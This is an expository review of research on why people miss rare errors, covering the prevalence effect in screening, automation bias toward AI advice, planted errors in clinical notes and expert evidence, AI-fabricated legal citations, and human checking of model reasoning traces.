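In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and they have since found it in radiologists and professional airport screeners, who also look for very rare targets. In North America, breast screening finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

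Most of the effect seems to be a change in response bias. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between searches in which targets were rare (usually in 2% to 5% of images) and searches in which about half the images had one. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Sensitivity changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

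Moving the criterion can be sensible. If half of the items are flawed, a checker who wants as many correct verdicts as possible should flag an item whenever the evidence is more probable for a flawed item than for a sound one. If only 1% are flawed, the evidence must be more than 99 times as probable for a flawed item. This assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, as it might be for a tumour, that offsets the rarity of flaws, and the checker should flag items as readily as if half of them were flawed.

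People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Some of the resulting misses are hasty answers, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people correct many of them when they can change their response. However, Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in harder searches the effect persists even when people can correct their answer or are asked to confirm it.

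The prevalence effect seems to apply separately to each kind of target. In a screening game with 78 illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the very rare items, which could explain part of the gap. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, a reader may meet errors in reasoning every week but almost never meet one particular false rule.

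### From pictures to arguments

Caruso and colleagues pooled only visual search studies, so their results are indirect evidence about readers of arguments. In the closest experiment on arguments, described earlier, people's verdicts on abstract syllogisms followed what researchers had told them about how many were valid. The response-bias part of the prevalence effect therefore probably applies to arguments too.

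Early stopping is likely to take a different form in reading an argument than in searching a picture, where the searcher may never look at the target. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in about 18% of the displays that had one, and in about 14% they looked at it but failed to report it. A person reading a short argument looks at nearly every line, so misses of the second kind should be more common. The reader can still cut short the work on each line, for instance by accepting it without asking what warrant it needs.

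Many laboratory searches also differ from clinical work in that people learn after each image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the shift in criterion considerably larger. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one set of experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, experts and novices became more reluctant to report a cell only when they got feedback. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback start applying the rare label more freely as real examples become rarer. Clinicians seldom learn which of the notes they accepted were wrong, so the effect on their criterion may be smaller than the laboratory figures suggest.

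### Accepting a machine's answer

A checker can also expect something to be right because a machine produced it. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to.

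According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experiment is one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

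| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. The table does not show how much worse they did than unaided readers, because it compares incorrect suggestions with correct ones, which may have raised the figures in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions about ten times as likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what people achieved without advice.

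In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. Users would have less reason to suspect a more reliable system, so they might accept an even larger share of its errors.

Some deference is reasonable, because advice from a system that is nearly always right is good evidence. A radiologist who wants the best single answer should take that advice into account. But if the radiologist's job is to catch the system's mistakes, agreement that comes from trusting the system adds no protection against them.

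*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports two findings that bear on written arguments. People defer more to a machine's output when it is hard to verify independently, and explanations of the machine's decision do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. In a randomised trial, wrong advice from a language model worsened physicians' diagnostic reasoning. It is less clear whether fluent wording makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports no study that tested it directly.

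### Planted errors in cases, notes and records

Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery at the edge of error*, studied how critical-care doctors detect and correct errors, partly by giving them written cases with embedded errors. Individual physicians found fewer than half of the errors. Senior doctors were better at finding errors that they could see only by combining several facts about the patient. The errors that residents (doctors in specialist training) detected were more often procedural.

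Each error in MEDEC, the set of clinical notes described earlier, is a mistake of judgement about the diagnosis, next step, treatment, drug or infectious organism. The set has no dose-entry slips or missing entries. Ben Abacha and colleagues created the errors in two ways. In one subset, annotators turned medical exam questions into notes and inserted a wrong answer. In the other, medical students replaced a term in real hospital notes with a similar but wrong one, making sure that the error contradicted at least two other parts of the note.

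The two doctors who checked the notes did better on different kinds. When they also had to identify the faulty sentence, the first was right on 77% of the exam-based notes and 42% of the hospital notes, while the second was right on 65% of the exam-based notes and 71% of the hospital notes. The first doctor correctly judged whether a hospital note contained an error 76% of the time, so this doctor mainly had trouble locating the error. A reader who notices that two statements conflict can easily pick the wrong one as the error.

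Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that the doctors outperformed the AI models of 2024. They did in overall accuracy, but much of the gap was response bias. The published figures imply that o1-preview flagged about 95% of the flawed notes and about 62% of the sound ones. Its d′ was therefore roughly 1.4, between the two doctors' values of roughly 1.7 and 1.1 (assuming that about half of the notes the doctors checked were flawed). A model that flags 62% of sound notes would still be of little use on a ward where most notes are right. Much stronger models have since replaced these.

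A patient's full record is harder to check than a note. An intensive-care patient generates more than 1,400 items of data a day, not counting notes and drug orders. For *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (2014), Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues created records for two imaginary patients in a hospital's electronic system, each with 14 safety problems. They gave 116 trainee doctors a written handover and ten minutes with one of the records, then asked them to present the case and the changes they would make. The trainees recognised 39% of the problems.

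| Error | Setting | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | Clinical note | 72% and 76% (two doctors) |
| Wrong diagnosis | Clinical note | 69% and 68% |
| Wrong next step | Clinical note | 60% and 63% |
| Dangerous change in vital signs over more than a day | Intensive-care record | 53% (trainees) |
| Too much sedation | Intensive-care record | 22% |
| Antibiotic dose wrong for the patient's kidneys | Intensive-care record | 21% |

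The table cannot show that doses are harder to check than diagnoses, because the settings differ in many ways. The doctors were looking for at most one error per note, whereas the trainees had ten minutes to find 14 problems while preparing to manage a patient. The antibiotic error also resembles a missing warrant more than a typing mistake, in that the dose would have been acceptable for someone with healthy kidneys, so a trainee had to connect the drug chart with laboratory results elsewhere in the record.

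On real wards, different staff catch different errors. The Hospitalist describes how two hospital doctors, Chaudhry and Olofinboba, counted 47 errors. They found 17 themselves, and pharmacists, nurses and other doctors found the other 30. Senior hospital doctors were more likely to detect treatment errors, and junior doctors drug errors. Such a count leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

*MedErrBench* (2026) criticises researchers' reliance on MEDEC because its notes are in one language and cover few types of error.

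### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals now use AI systems to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician checks and sends. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this check by asking primary-care doctors to edit drafts, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

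The doctors did much better on MEDEC, flagging about 81% and 71% of the flawed notes. Automation bias is one possible reason for the gap. But the MEDEC doctors were also explicitly told to look for an error, and half of their notes had one, whereas someone editing a reply is mainly trying to answer the patient. No experiment has separated these causes by giving the same doctors the same errors while varying the instructions and the stated author of the text.

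It is surprising that the doctors found omissions about as often as false statements, because a false statement is on the page, while noticing an omission requires the reader to think of what should have been there. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. The AI judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* did have much more trouble with omissions. Changing their instructions or taking several votes changed how readily they objected but did not make them usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. The paper describes its comparison with doctors as only indicative, since the tasks and texts differed.

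Clinicians may be more selective in practice than in an experiment that requires them to edit every draft. At a large New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the AI drafts available to them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots and a near-universal need for editing. If clinicians throw away the worst drafts, fewer errors will reach patients than a miss rate of 70% suggests. But a doctor can edit a draft without checking it, shortening the reply and improving its tone while leaving the wrong advice in place.

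Thorough checking may also use up the time that AI drafts are meant to save. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors report that correcting the AI's replies may take longer than writing them from scratch (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

Human review can work very well in better conditions. *For the record* reports that review by clinicians cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in these notes, so nobody had reason to expect a clean text. Clinicians reviewing their own dictation also know what it should say, unlike a doctor reading an unfamiliar draft.

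### Warnings, slower searches and checklists

Comparing MEDEC with the drafted replies suggests that telling people to look for errors helps, but the evidence is weak because the two differed in many other ways. Visual search researchers have changed people's expectations more directly, by giving them false feedback that exaggerates how many targets they have missed. This makes people report more targets, but Caruso and colleagues note that in a simulated mammography task it made them too ready to report cancer. A strong warning could have the same drawback, and the results with drafted replies do not show how often doctors changed something that was already right.

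Forcing people to search more thoroughly has mostly failed. Becker and colleagues review attempts to show searchers which parts of an image they had not looked at, to split the image in half, and to impose a delay before the answer. None removed the prevalence effect. The effect did disappear when people were told to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. They often picked the real target even when targets were rare. But this method produces a candidate in every image, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the candidate was really a target. Asking a reader to name the weakest step in an argument would presumably have the same problem. It directs attention well, but the reader still has to decide whether that step is wrong.

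There is little evidence on checklists for finding errors of reasoning. The nearest clinical result comes from Stephenson and colleagues, who reviewed missed problems with trainees after each test. They followed a fixed order, starting with laboratory results and moving on to drug doses, vital signs and the ventilator. At least a week later, they retested 25 trainees on the other patient, and these trainees' average rose from 40% to 63%. Among people taking the test again, 48% recognized the wrong antibiotic dose, compared with 21% of first-timers.

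General experience probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because even the most senior trainees had found only 49% of the problems on their first attempt. But the two cases shared several kinds of problem, and everyone who came back had received the debriefing, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the fixed order and how much from knowing what the researchers tended to plant. The score also didn't count false alarms, and the checklist for clinical trial reviewers described earlier increased both hits and false alarms.

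### Independent second checks

Several reviewers may miss the same rare targets, which would reduce the large gains expected when reviewers work independently and miss different things. Chen and Howe cite an experiment by Wolfe and others in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, since another team found that double reading did reduce the prevalence effect.

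How the verdicts are combined also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) pooled the judgements of people who label examples for AI systems. Pooling usually reduced both misses and false alarms, but the prevalence effect remained. In one condition with 10% positive items, individual labellers missed more than half of the positives, and adding more judgements did not reduce the misses.

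If each of three independent checkers has a 60% chance of missing an error, a majority vote will miss it 65% of the time, which is slightly worse than one person checking alone. If a single objection is enough to trigger a closer look, the error gets past all three only 22% of the time, but their false alarms also add up. As a compromise, breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria has two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third decides if they disagree.

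### Seeding known errors

If people check badly because they rarely find anything, an organisation can plant things for them to find. Airport scanners in many countries add images of fake weapons to the scans of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. These images have mainly been used to train screeners and monitor their performance, but they might also keep screeners looking for real weapons.

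In an early laboratory version, Wolfe and others took a long series of images, 2% of which had targets, and inserted short runs in which half did. People got feedback only during the runs. In the rest of the series, their miss rate fell to the level of a search with common targets, but their false alarms rose and their sensitivity stayed about the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only this one of the seven remedies the team tried increased detection. Two later studies, with airport screeners and with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that such runs also improved sensitivity.

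Becker and colleagues scattered the known targets through the series. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which had a target. Adding 50 displays that all had a target increased the hit rate on the original displays without a measurable rise in false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. The researchers attribute the gain to better searching rather than a greater willingness to report targets. The eye movements support this explanation, since students looked at about the same number of items as before but were less likely to overlook the target entirely.

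The false-alarm figures are weaker support. If false alarms start at 1%, a change in criterion large enough to raise hits from 68% to 76% would raise false alarms only to about 1.8%. This increase of about one false alarm per student would be easy to miss.

Chen and Howe compared seeding with double reading, with each person examining the same number of images. In their double reading, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the seeded version, one person examined each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always had a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Other people then reviewed whatever the first person had flagged. In the first experiment, people took an average of 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target in the seeded version, compared with 13.5 seconds in double reading. In the second, with targets that looked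 more like tumours, seeding increased both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity about the same. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so a modest advantage for either method could have gone unnoticed. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial of seeding.

The benefit depends on which errors are seeded. When Becker and colleagues seeded only one of two possible targets, people got better at finding that one and no better at finding the other. In the decoy experiments by Wolfe's team, a frequent tool helped people find a rare tool, but a frequent water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. These results suggest that seeding notes with wrong doses might help doctors catch wrong doses but not mistaken diagnoses or missing entries. Experiments on text would have to establish how similar the seeded errors must be to the real ones. A hospital that seeded live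 records would also need a dependable way to remove every false entry before anyone acted on it.

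## Knowing what would count as an error: judges, jurors and lawyers

A reader may miss an error because they didn't read the step carefully, or because they didn't know it was an error. Warnings and seeded errors can make people look harder, but someone who believes that any number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24 could reread that step many times and still accept it.

Researchers can separate these failures by checking whether the reader took in the faulty step. In one experiment on contradictory texts, people correctly answered direct questions about inconsistencies they had let pass, so they had the necessary knowledge but had not used it. Courts are a good place to study the other failure, lacking that knowledge, because judges, jurors and lawyers have to assess statistics and experiments, and most of them were never trained to do so.

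### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose a criminal left blood at the scene, and 1 person in 10,000 has the same genetic profile. The prosecutor argues:

1. If the defendant did not leave the blood, the chance that he would match it is 1 in 10,000.
2. He matches it.
3. So the chance that he did not leave the blood is 1 in 10,000.

Step 3 does not follow, because step 1 gives the chance that an innocent person matches, not the chance that a matching person is innocent. Suppose the blood could have come from any of 100,000 people. The person who left it matches, and about ten of the other 99,999 will match by chance. The defendant is one of these 11 or so people, so if nothing else links him to the crime, the chance that he left the blood is about 9%, not 99.99%.

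The defence might then argue that a match shared by 11 people proves almost nothing. That is also wrong, because the match has narrowed the field from 100,000 people to 11. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds after the match = odds before the match × 10,000

because a match is 10,000 times as likely if the defendant left the blood as if he did not. Odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 1 to 10. If other evidence had already put the chance at 10%, odds of 1 to 9 would become about 1,111 to 1, or over 99.9%. The prosecutor's argument leaves out this starting point, and a juror has to know that it matters in order to miss it.

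Thompson and Schumann named these errors the prosecutor's fallacy and the defense attorney's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). An experienced prosecutor had insisted to one of the researchers that a match on a blood type found in 10% of people meant a 90% chance of guilt. By the same logic, if all lawyers and 10% of the general population own a briefcase, a man with a briefcase would have a 90% chance of being a lawyer.

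Seventy-three undergraduates read a description of a murder in which the killer had left blood of a type found in 1% of people. A detective had thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour was guilty, and then learned that the neighbour had this blood type. The students read a prosecution argument and a defence argument, each containing a different fallacy, and said whether the reasoning in each was correct. Twenty-one students (29%) accepted the prosecution argument and 50 (68%) accepted the defence argument. Only 16 rejected both. Fourteen accepted both, although the arguments have opposite conclusions about whether the blood evidence matters.

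Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because each argument was only four sentences long and the students were asked to judge it. Rejecting a bad argument did not show that a student understood the problem, since 36 of the 52 who rejected the prosecution argument accepted the defence one. The students did not have to say what was wrong, and there was no sound argument for comparison, so the study can't provide a d′.

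The arguments also affected the students' estimates of guilt, though not by much. On average, they thought the detective's estimate should be 31% after they read the prosecution argument and 24% after they read the defence argument. Bayes' theorem gives 92%. Of the 146 answers, 82 left the estimate at 10%, and only four were 99%, the prosecution's figure. Even among the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution argument, 18 left it at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have sensed something "fishy" and decided to ignore the blood evidence. If so, they detected an error without locating it, and rejected good evidence as well as the faulty inference.

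Wording also affected the students' estimates in another experiment. The 144 students read about a robbery in which a hair from the robber's mask matched a suspect's. When an expert said there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent, 22% of students put the chance of guilt at exactly 98%, the figure produced by the prosecutor's fallacy. When the expert said that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, only 4% did. But the average estimate also fell from 72% to 53%, further from the 93% average that Bayes' theorem gives when applied to the students' own starting estimates.

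### Flawed experiments before judges and jurors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for deciding whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* cites a survey in which 91% of state judges approved of this role, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them for it. Few understood two of the criteria the Court had suggested, error rates and falsifiability (whether evidence could show a theory to be wrong).

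Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether judges recognise a badly designed experiment. The judges read about a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about her study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women. For some judges the study was sound, and for others it had one planted flaw. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) did a similar experiment with people eligible for jury service. In their version of the expert's study, men saw advertisements and then a woman interviewed them.

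| Version of the study | What was wrong in the jurors' version | Judges who would admit it | Jurors' rating of its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing | 17% | – |
| No control group | Every man saw sexualised advertisements | 11% | Lower than for the sound study |
| Confound | A different woman interviewed each group | 17% | No reliable difference |
| Biased experimenter | The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen | 24% | No reliable difference |

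A confound is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Here, the men might have behaved differently because they met different women.

The judges were strict but did not distinguish the sound study from the flawed ones. They would have excluded even the sound study 83% of the time. If excluding a study counts as flagging an error, d′ is about 0.3 for the missing control group, 0 for the confound and −0.2 for the biased experimenter. The differences between versions were not statistically reliable. Whether the study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal made no difference either.

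Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with the confound lower. General skepticism would have lowered both ratings, so this looks like skill in telling the two apart. But training made no difference for the other two flaws, and it was not randomly assigned, so judges who chose to study science may have differed in other ways.

Lawyers who read the same materials did no better. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reports that 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the study. This may be a sensible tactic, because a lawyer has little to lose by objecting to the other side's expert. But the lawyers also questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. Tactics are a weaker explanation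 for this if the lawyers could tell which objections were strong.

Chorn and Kovera (2019) found much the same with 111 judges, 95 lawyers and a different kind of evidence, an intelligence test. According to Palo Alto University, judges' decisions did not depend on whether the test was reliable or whether the psychologist giving it already expected a certain result. Lawyers' ratings reflected the test's reliability but not the psychologist's expectations. This time the judges admitted most of the evidence, so judges can exclude evidence much more readily in some cases than in others and still be poor at telling good evidence from bad.

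Results are mixed on whether jurors notice a missing control group. Jurors in the 2009 experiment gave lower ratings to a study that lacked a control group, but their verdicts did not change. But Kovera's later overview lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise, and in some experiments only people who enjoy demanding thinking noticed them.

Another experiment provides the clearest evidence that jurors can see a flaw without recognising it as one. In it, 223 Californians eligible for jury service read about a child abuse trial in which an expert described a study of how suggestive questions affect children's memories. Some read a sound version of the study, and others read a version with one of the same three types of flaw. The researchers asked them factual questions about the study's design. Among those who read the version with a confound, 86% correctly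 said that the two groups of children had answered questions about different things. Among those who read the version with a biased experimenter, 90% knew that the interviewer had been aware of the expected result. Yet neither group rated the study reliably lower than people who read the sound version. Each question had only two possible answers, so some people must have guessed correctly, but the pattern was the same when the researchers left out everyone who had answered incorrectly.

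These jurors had evidently read and remembered the faulty part. An interviewer's expectations do not make a study worthless, so some jurors may have recognised the flaw and thought it minor, as some mathematicians did with omissions in proofs. But most people have never had a reason to learn why an interviewer should not know the expected result, so it seems more likely that the jurors did not know this was a flaw. Asking them to explain their ratings would have helped to settle the question.

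Even when people recognise a weakness in the evidence, it may not affect their verdict. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people short criminal cases in which the defence cited research on false memories. Some studies had about 10 participants and others about 1,000. In one experiment, people with doctorates rated their confidence in the small studies at 43 out of 100 on average and in the large ones at 70, while laypeople gave them 53 and 68. Study size did not reliably affect judgements of guilt. This result is hard to interpret because there were no cases without research for comparison. Participants may have thought that a study of memory in general, however large, had little bearing on the particular witness. Only people with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses (which pool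 several studies) more than single studies, although everyone had read definitions of these terms and passed a test on them.

### Do courtroom safeguards help?

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court argued that if a judge admitted bad science, jurors would still have the help of cross-examination, contrary evidence and the judge's instructions. AI debate, which a later section covers, similarly relies on an opponent to expose bad arguments.

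Cross-examination seems to help most with flaws that jurors can almost recognise for themselves. According to Kovera's overview, it helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not an unreliable test or a study that did not measure what it was supposed to. In Chorn and Kovera's experiment with 192 mock jurors, some heard the expert admit under cross-examination that her expectations could have made the test invalid. Hearing this did not help them judge the quality of the test.

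Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had more success. They played a recording of a trial to 192 students in 32 six-person juries. The plaintiff said that chemicals at work had caused his cancer. One expert relied on a sound rat study, and the other on a study with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. Every jury heard the lawyers question both experts about their credentials and fees. Some juries also heard a lawyer point out the faults in the weaker study.

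After the juries deliberated, students who had not heard about the faults rated the better expert only 0.40 points more credible than the weaker one on a six-point scale. The gap was 1.55 points among students who had heard about them. These students trusted the weaker expert less and the better one slightly more, so they had not just become suspicious of experts in general.

The effect on verdicts is less certain. The researchers scored each student's verdict and confidence on a 22-point scale, where higher scores meant more confidence in the verdict that the better study supported. In their statistical model, the estimated benefit of hearing about the faults was 4.17 points (95% confidence interval 1.85 to 6.49). But the raw averages after deliberation, 17.5 and 16.5, differ by only about one point. The model includes interactions with other factors, so its estimate need not match the average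 difference, and the raw figures are probably a better guide to the practical benefit.

Nineteen of the 32 juries did not reach the verdict that the better study supported, some because they could not agree within half an hour. Juries were more likely to reach that verdict when the members who already favoured it talked more about the experts' credentials and fees than about their research, compared with other juries. So a jury can reach the right verdict partly for irrelevant reasons.

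Opposing experts have been less helpful. In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, an expert for the prosecution challenged one for the defence. Jurors became more sceptical of both experts and more likely to convict, whether or not the defence expert's study was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. In signal detection terms, their response bias changed. Kovera's overview mentions one exception, an experiment in which the opposing expert gave jurors much more specific help than a general warning, using a visual demonstration to take them through the flaws and explain how they invalidated the conclusion.

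There is little evidence on whether judges' instructions help jurors recognise bad science, and the overview lists no experiment that tested this. The Supreme Court had in mind instructions on the burden of proof, which cover how sure jurors must be before they convict, not what a confound is. The nearest test of a short explanation comes from Wiechert and colleagues, who provided definitions that did not lead laypeople to put more trust in replications.

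### Fabricated cases in legal documents

Judges and lawyers support many steps in their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and AI systems sometimes invent such decisions. Lawyers know that a decision has to exist before they can rely on it, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. So when a lawyer files a fabricated one, probably nobody checked it, and automation bias may be part of the reason.

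Fabricated material can also come from a judge's own office. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeals court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that it does not contain, and cited statements from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which his office then issued by mistake without the usual review.

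The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and the court replaced the order. Although the court knew by then that the first version had serious errors, the new version still cited a case that does not exist. This is a small example of a warning failing to produce a full check. People who receive a list of mistakes may correct those without checking the rest. On 22 October 2026, the appeals court threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge, as Reuters reported in *Appeals court lifts block on Mississippi's DEI ban, ejects judge over AI errors* (2026).

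A real case that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because the citation passes a database search and someone has to read the decision. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes three filings that contained both fictitious cases and inaccurate accounts of what courts had decided. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations, and with them the easiest sign of the error, but left the false statements of law in the brief.

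Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's citations, and they sometimes find false ones. In New York, a judge ordered a lawyer who had submitted false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In a Delaware case, the court found the false citations itself, and one of the three lawyers responsible said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

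We can't tell from these incidents how often lawyers and judges catch such errors, because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed or that lawyers removed before filing.

Controlled experiments could measure the detection rate, but few have planted a single flaw in legal reasoning. There seems to be no well-established study in which lawyers review AI-written memos or contracts with known errors, as doctors did with clinical notes in MEDEC. The experiments on expert evidence only partly fill this gap because they test lawyers on scientific method rather than law.

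A useful experiment would give lawyers a set of mostly sound memos. Some would cite a case that does not exist, some would misdescribe a real one, and some would draw a conclusion that does not follow from cases they describe correctly. Giving half the lawyers a warning and extra time would show how many misses come from not checking. Asking all the lawyers about the faulty step afterwards would show whether those who still missed it could recognise the error.

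## Finding the wrong step in a model's reasoning trace

Many AI systems now display a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, beside their answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer may have only the trace to check. Experiments that ask people to find the wrong step in a trace use short solutions to easy problems, so participants rarely lack the knowledge to recognize the error. Judges and jurors, by contrast, often let a flawed experiment pass because they did not know what was wrong with it. The trace experiments mainly test whether people check each step, and whether the way a trace is presented makes checking easier.

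### One solution, four layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 university students each check ten solutions to grade-school word problems. The solutions had four to seven steps. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They had no time limit.

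Each student saw one of four layouts. The first was plain text. The other three had the same content, plus a summary of the problem's quantities, a separate colour for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps. Of these three, one kept the steps as text, one turned them into lines of simple code, and one drew a graph with arrows showing how each quantity led to the next.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
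|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

Each student judged nine flawed solutions and one sound one, so a student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90% on verdicts, more than any of the groups. Having only one sound solution per student also makes it hard to tell skill from readiness to object. Still, the students who used the graph caught more errors. Students who used plain text judged 7.35 of the ten solutions correctly on average. At most one of those was the sound solution, so they caught between 6.35 and 7.35 of the nine flawed ones, or 71% to 82%. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the graph.

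Locating the error is a more informative test, because a random choice of step would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. A student who had merely become more suspicious would often have blamed the wrong step. However, students named a step only when they had called a solution incorrect. If the 66.1% figure excludes errors they missed entirely, students with plain text located only about half of all the planted errors.

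The paper reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The comparisons between plain text and each of the other layouts do differ by outcome, and they support an improvement in verdicts and localisation but show no reliable difference in time.

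The graph may not have been the main reason for the improvement. It beat plain text by 19 percentage points on localisation, but interactive text beat plain text by 13, and the three interactive layouts did not differ reliably in their verdict scores. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The room measures 5 feet by 10, so the answer is 50. Suppose a solution gets the width right but treats the length as 20 feet. With plain text, the reader has to remember or look up what the 20 stood for. In an interactive layout, the number has its own colour and also appears in the summary, which makes the mistake easier to see. The summary, colours and buttons always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

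### Formats that change the text

Lim and colleagues tested six formats for organising a model's reasoning and found that some made errors harder to locate. They prompted GPT-5 to write a trace in each format for every problem. In the error-finding part of the study, each of 50 participants judged one problem in all six formats. Only some of the traces had a planted error.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Wrong step identified | False alarms | Chosen as most helpful overall |
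|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 of 50 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 of 50 |
| Several sampled solutions | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 of 50 |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 of 50 |
| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 of 50 |
| A general template, then its use | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 of 50 |

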